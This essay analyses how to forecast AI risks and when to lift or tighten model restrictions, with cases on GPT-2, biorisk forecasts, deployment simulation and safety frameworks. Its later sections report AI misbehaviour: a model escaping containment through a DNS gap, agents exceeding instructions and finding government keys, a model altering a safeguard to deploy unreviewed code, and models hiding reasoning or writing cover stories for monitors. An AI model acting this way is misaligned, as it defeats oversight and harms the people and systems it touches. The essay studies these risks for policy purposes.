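A developer that withholds a model can still test what it can do, but can't observe how many people would have misused it or how much damage they would have done. If a forecast depends on the model helping novices through a laboratory procedure, and a good trial finds that it doesn't, the forecast loses most of its support. A positive result strengthens the forecast by less, because the harm also depends on other steps that could fail.

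Researchers can also compare places or periods with different access. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. In their first paper, they estimated that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass such blocks. In a later version, with over 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

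The two versions differ enough to show that such comparisons are fragile, even for computer code, which is easy to count. Both also measured the benefits people lost, not the harm the block prevented. A similar comparison might work for phishing or fraud, which are common enough for a change to show within a month. It would not work for rare attacks. Attackers in a blocked country can also use the same workarounds as programmers.

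A third check becomes possible when someone else releases a similar model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, came out in November 2026. If attacks increase sharply over the following months, Anthropic's April warning will look better founded. If they don't, Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, or defenders may have repaired enough software in the meantime to prevent them.

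One way to separate those explanations is to look at the thousands of reported flaws that maintainers had not patched when Kimi came out. If attackers with Kimi don't exploit those flaws for a year, repairs can't explain the lack of attacks, and the April forecast probably overestimated attackers' interest or ability.

### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

When a forecast of catastrophe cannot be checked, we can test the forecaster on smaller events that come sooner, such as whether someone will publish a working jailbreak within a week of a release. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use.

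Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who always gives the average rate can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases. The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. For n forecasts it is

(1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

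Suppose three people forecast whether someone will publish a jailbreak for each of ten new models within a week, and this happens for five of the models. Ana says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for five models, four of which are jailbroken, and 20% for the other five, one of which is jailbroken. Carla says 100% where Ben says 80%, and 0% where he says 20%.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score |
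|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | Yes | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16 |
| Carla | No | (8 × 0 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.20 |

Ben has the best score. Carla knows as much as he does, but her certainty hurts her score more on the two models she gets wrong than it helps on the other eight.

The score is almost useless for very rare events. If one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%, both will score close to zero after a quiet year. It would take about 250 quiet years for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. People who want to compare the forecasters earlier have to score them on questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill carries over. It may not, since judging how fast someone will publish a jailbreak takes different knowledge from judging how many people want to start an epidemic.

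A release decision needs two forecasts, one of what will happen if the model is released and one of what will happen if it is withheld. Only the forecast for the option the developer chooses can be scored. A forecaster who doesn't know which option that will be has a reason to be careful with both, but forecasts of what withheld models would have done still go unscored.

### GPT-2: a restriction that ended in full release

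OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 in 2019 is a useful case because the company eventually released the model it had withheld, so people could observe what happened without the restriction. GPT-2 continued text that a user had begun. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI warned that people could use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI did not give a probability or a time period for these harms. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of making it harder for academics to study the model.

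OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, while it shared the withheld ones with research partners:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Evidence at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Samples of the model's writing and a list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | How easily people could produce coherent text with each size, and how soon others might replicate the model |
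| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from The New York Times |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated its credibility at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version, and a detector caught about 95% of its text |

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also found they could train the model to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. All of this was evidence of what the model could do. To learn how people would use it, OpenAI mostly watched for misuse of the smaller versions, and in November it reported seeing no strong evidence of any.

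In August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. They put the computing cost at about $50,000. Their release meant that anyone could get a similar model without OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replication earlier that summer but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI.

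No wave of machine-written disinformation followed either release. Restriction can't explain that absence after November 2019, so the forecast was probably too pessimistic about GPT-2. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody can identify all machine-written text and small-scale misuse could have gone unnoticed.

The forecast was more accurate about what later models would make possible. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had worried most about disinformation, but that the misuse it saw of its later models included spam for dubious medical products. In May 2024, it reported shutting down five covert influence operations that had used its models. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. OpenAI had warned of a real kind of misuse, but several years and several model generations too early. If the original warning had included a date and a probability, that error would have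 been clear much sooner.

The nine-month delay did little harm, since few people depended on GPT-2, and it led to some of the first research on how convincing such text is. But the evidence gathered at each stage could hardly have justified withholding the full model for longer. Readers found its text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, so releasing it added little risk.

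### Forecasts of biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

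That condition had already been met. Working with the test's developers, the institute found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, performed as well as the virologists. Most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030, so they were wrong by at least five years about a nearer event that could be checked. The experts also estimated that the risk would fall back to about 0.4% if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers kept strong safeguards on their models.

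The error about timing does not show that 1.5% was right. A high score on a written test matters only if it helps people in a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues tested that link in their trial of 153 novices with and without AI. Before anyone knew the results, 77 people forecast them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their median forecasts with what happened:

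| | Completed all core tasks with internet only | Completed them with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help, but it made no measurable difference. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups could also be chance. The virologists were closer than the superforecasters on how much AI would help, which matters more than the success rate for a decision about releasing a model. Their medians imply that AI would raise a novice's chances by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double them.

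Before the trial, these forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although o3 had met the virology condition months earlier. If people reacted to new abilities as the 2025 experts had said they would, the figure should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, and models may not have met the other conditions. Still, it is a reason to doubt people's predictions of how much a future discovery would alarm them.

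Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be reasonable even though the result surprised most of them, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and an attacker need not be a novice. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately gave estimates similar to the rest, with a median of 0.18% before the result and 0.10% afterwards.

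The estimates also moved closer together. The middle half of the original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Parry and colleagues see the narrower range as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

The same people have said in advance how a new result would change their forecast. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A new trial could show within months whether they are underestimating AI, as the experts did with the virology test.

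### Simulating a release

Developers can check forecasts of a model's everyday misbehaviour much faster. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI now uses. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for a list of faults. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers measure the same faults in real use.

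For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives five of them, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Earlier model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

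The first forecast accurately predicted a threefold increase that the older model gave little reason to expect. The last forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this fault would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to fixable differences between the simulated and the real software.

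Over all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. But it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them. The method was clearly more useful than OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, compared with seven for those tests.

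Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before the release in March 2026. They revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The forecasts in the table were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, though not strictly before them.

The method also reduces the problem of models that recognise tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test conversations as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated ones and 5.4% of real ones. People outside OpenAI can also use a version of the method. Forecasts based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

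OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to agents. This is harder because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed, so a second model simulated the tools' responses. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. The true reduction could be between about 30% and 70%, because the counts are small, and this range assumes the flags are independent.

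The card came out on the day of Astra's release, so it gives forecast rates but no observed rates. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring only if Astra writes down its suspicions. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers give the model different work.

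Like other tests, simulation will usually miss very rare failures, and it forecasts what a model does, not how much damage follows.

OpenAI could run the same simulation on a model it decides to withhold, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would never see the rates in public use. It would have to trust a method it has tested only on models it released, much as a bail algorithm is trained only on outcomes for defendants whom judges released. If its staff keep using the withheld model under monitoring, the company can still compare the simulated rates with the rates in staff use. That would test the forecast for accidents and overreach, but not for deliberate misuse, because the staff are not trying to attack anyone.

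## When should a restriction be lifted or tightened?

A developer or government that restricts a model because of a forecast should reconsider the restriction when new evidence moves the forecast across the decision threshold. Few have said in advance what that evidence would be. They also face pressure to keep some restrictions that are no longer justified and to lift others that still are.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

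Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the danger is real) / P(evidence if it is not).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% probability that a model gives attackers real help, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer then runs a trial that has a 30% chance of finding no effect if the help is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. If the trial finds no effect, the odds fall by two thirds to 1 to 27, a probability of about 3.6%. The table compares this with two other kinds of evidence.

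| Evidence | Probability if the help is real | Probability if it is not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial finds no effect | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| Trial finds an effect | 0.7 | 0.1 | 44% |
| A period passes without an attack | 0.95 | 1 | 9.5% |

The quiet period hardly changes the forecast, because even a dangerous model probably would not have caused an attack in that time. About 21 such periods in a row would be needed to lower the forecast as much as the one trial did. If the developer was withholding the model at the time, the quiet period is even weaker evidence.

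Real trials can be much less informative than this invented one. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If "real help" means such a doubling, and the trial had a 95% chance of finding no effect if there was none, its null result would lower a 10% forecast only to about 7%.

In an earlier example, filters were worthwhile once the probability that a model had a dangerous ability passed about 3%, and full withdrawal was worthwhile once it passed 45%. After a first trial that found no effect, the forecast is 3.6%, so the developer should keep the filters. If a second, independent trial also found no effect, the forecast would fall to 1.2% and the developer could remove them. If the first trial had found an effect, the forecast would have risen to 44%, almost enough to justify withdrawal.

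A developer that used the same forecast threshold for imposing and lifting a restriction might switch back and forth as small pieces of evidence arrived, which would disrupt customers who build products around the model. It can avoid this by lifting a restriction only when the forecast is somewhat below the level at which it would impose one. The gap can be small for hosted access, where the developer can correct a mistake, but it should be much larger for open weights, because publication can't be undone.

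### Conditions, review dates and expiry

The simplest way to prepare for revision is to state in advance what would end the restriction, much as Amazon set the rule for its uplift trial beforehand. This also stops critics from asking for more each time. Outsiders must be able to check whether the condition has been met, which they can't do with Anthropic's condition for releasing a Mythos-class model.

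A fixed review date makes someone look at the evidence even if nothing dramatic has happened. The interval between reviews should depend on how fast the forecast goes out of date. Open models trail closed ones in cyberattack capability by roughly four to seven months, so an annual review of a cybersecurity restriction could easily come after the restriction had lost most of its value.

With automatic expiry, a restriction ends unless someone renews it, so the people who want to keep it have to make the case. Expiry dates don't always work that way. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but it then made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until 2020. For a ban on publishing a model's weights, a review date is safer than automatic expiry, because if officials miss the expiry deadline,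 a developer can irrevocably publish the weights before they renew the ban.

### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks with capability thresholds make if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, the company adds the promised protections. METR proposed the first such frameworks, and in 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, became the best-known advocate of if-then commitments in general.

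*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared these commitments to an early version of a software product. Companies publish something rough, try it out and fix the problems they find. Karnofsky thought that rigorous answers might be impossible until dangerous systems existed, and that mature risk management could take decades. If companies waited for it, they would probably do very little in the meantime. He suggested that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

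Laws are harder to revise. As Karnofsky pointed out, every amendment means a new political fight, possibly with a different balance of power, and removing powers from an agency can take another. He suggested that legislators require companies to have risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. He also suggested creating expert institutes that publish advice but cannot enforce it, and giving them more power later if they earn it. California's SB 53 follows the first suggestion fairly closely.

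The weakness of Karnofsky's approach is that a company free to revise its rules can also loosen them. Anthropic has rewritten its policy often and would score well if we only counted revisions. We also have to ask whether each change tightened or loosened the rules, and what evidence prompted it. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he had a personal interest in how people judged such policies.

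In most if-then commitments, the company also says what it will add if a model turns out to be dangerous, but not what it will remove if the model turns out to be harmless.

The rule can apply to a single activity rather than a whole model. In August 2026, OpenAI described new monitoring of its research systems that urgently alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a rule-out standard with a deadline, and OpenAI can use it because pausing one activity for a few hours causes little disruption.

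### What companies say about loosening safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will review the dangers it tracks "periodically" or when it learns something significant, but gives no dates. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to repair. A danger that stops meeting even one of these criteria can come off the list.

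OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks this way in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by watching for violations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society as a whole has to respond to AI persuasion, but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, which is not evidence that its models had become less persuasive.

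OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with a Critical ability until it has "specified" safeguards that would be good enough. Read literally, that condition could be met by writing a standard, but the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards do so, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees their decision. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch thought the new version clearer than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But ailabwatch concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it contained almost nothing about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

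OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, tell the public, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

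OpenAI's later framework is more useful for tightening restrictions. It requires OpenAI, in line with the EU code, to record what might later undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. A company could also record what would make each restriction unnecessary.

No company is known to have moved a model to a lower safeguard level because tests had cleared it. Anthropic said it might do this with Claude Opus 4, but its tests never became conclusive enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes the nearest example, which involved the company's internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff with early access saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control, then restored limited access. OpenAI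 ended the pause because it had improved the safeguards, which it could do because it had let some people use the model first.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had a Critical ability in cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. After more tests, OpenAI concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model. OpenAI had widened access after raising its estimate of Astra's abilities, which makes sense only if the safeguards had improved by more than enough to compensate. They may well have, but OpenAI published no estimate of the remaining risk before and after, so outsiders cannot check.

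### Why restrictions persist and why they erode

An official who lifts a restriction takes the blame if something goes wrong, while few people complain if the official keeps it. Blood donation is an example from outside AI. In 1985 the US Food and Drug Administration, fearing HIV, advised blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977. By the early 2000s, blood banks could detect the virus within about two weeks of infection, yet the agency kept the lifetime ban until 2015. It then ended the ban and set a one-year waiting period, which it cut to three months in 2020. In 2023 it replaced the waiting period with questions for every donor about recent behaviour.

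Fear of blame was probably only one reason for the delay, along with prejudice and a shortage of data on what a change would do. But officials had seen France imprison the head of its national transfusion centre for distributing contaminated blood products, and they ran no comparable risk by turning away healthy donors.

No AI restriction has lasted long enough to show this pattern clearly. Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards as a precaution in May 2025 and has kept them since, but inconclusive tests explain that at least as well as fear of blame does. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, perhaps because so many customers had noticed the loss and complained. Restrictions on a model that nobody outside the company has used are more likely to last too long.

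Cases of developers weakening their own safety commitments are better documented. Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before first applying it to Opus 4, and in February 2026 it dropped its implied promise to pause, partly because competitors would continue anyway. OpenAI's 2025 framework is a weaker example. Fortune reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with precautions, and even "critical risk" models if a rival had already released one. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the first change was smaller than it sounds. The second would let OpenAI lower its standard in response to a competitor's release.

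In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules, 11 days after it had said that Astra might meet the Critical threshold and two weeks before it confirmed that Astra did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the announcement to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. The changes OpenAI described that day added requirements, such as stricter isolation of its research systems and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Rewriting rules just as a model reaches them still invites suspicion, but a company may learn what a threshold should require only when it gets close. To tell whether a company is applying what it has learned or weakening its rules, outsiders need to compare the old rule with the new one and ask whether the model would have passed both.

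### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in three months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, in which its models also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately and let each resume once it was secure. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather what it called "more evidence of alignment".

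The second halt came after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. It got out through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. OpenAI said that the model had gained only limited internet access and that the company had contained the incident.

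OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, 25 September, hours after disclosing a different problem. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they found developer keys for a Department of Education service, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026) reported the two announcements together in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, but OpenAI linked the pause to the escape in its incident report.

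The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Three days later it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but the public learned this only on 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had barred internet access during this training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that internal use of the most advanced models had also resumed.

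This was a serious test, because agents that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software are capable attackers. But finding and fixing flaws mainly shows that the defences had been weak. Better evidence would be a later round in which equally capable agents tried hard and found nothing. Even then, OpenAI would have to consider whether an agent that wanted to escape might not report a flaw it had found. The ban on internet access is easier to trust because it does not depend on how a model behaves. However, September's escape also began in an environment that was supposed to be restricted.

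Outsiders had little chance to check whether the company's confidence was justified. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. It would have been better to resume only after an outside team had attacked the new defences for a stated time and failed to get past them.

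The pause still had few downsides and was easy to reverse, so OpenAI did not need strong evidence to begin it. Short pauses that a company expects to repeat may be more realistic than one long stop, as long as the company doesn't end each one just because a week has passed.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted restrictions that would last much longer. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to use future frontier models only internally, and others wanted companies to stop training new ones.

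They worried about the models' own behavior as well as misuse. More capable models become better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the models' written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully".

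An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models.

Ending a restriction imposed because a model may be hiding harmful aims would take unusual evidence. If the model can deceive its testers, good behaviour in tests is about as informative as a period without incidents. Suppose there is a 20% probability that a model has harmful aims and hides them. If such a model would pass ordinary safety tests 95% of the time, and a harmless one would always pass, a pass lowers that probability only to about 19%.

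Researchers could learn more from a method whose failure rate they had measured. They might train some models to deceive on purpose, then test how often a detector that reads a model's internal activity catches them. If it catches 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, a model it doesn't flag would go from a 20% probability of being deceptive to about 5%. This assumes that models which learn to deceive on their own are as easy to catch as those trained to do it, and nobody yet knows whether they are.

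Internal use can supply some of the missing evidence, as it did with OpenAI's long-task model, but it is also dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in and the September escape both involved models that the public had never used. Reserving a model for staff prevents most misuse by outsiders, but the model could still attack other companies' systems, and someone could still steal its weights. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass its technical controls could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Internal-only models therefore need at least as much containment and monitoring as released models, and outside evaluators should be able to test those safeguards.

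Stopping training would avoid the dangers of the next model, but evidence about that model would be harder to get, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. Researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, as OpenAI was doing in August, or show that their methods can control the strongest models already built. If only one company stopped, its rivals could keep building, so the stop would avert only part of the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly endorsed the proposal.

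The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) also reported that some people see a middle course, in which companies withhold the models but sell limited products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. The danger would then depend heavily on the product. A model that only returns a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, has far less opportunity to do harm than an agent working inside a customer's network.
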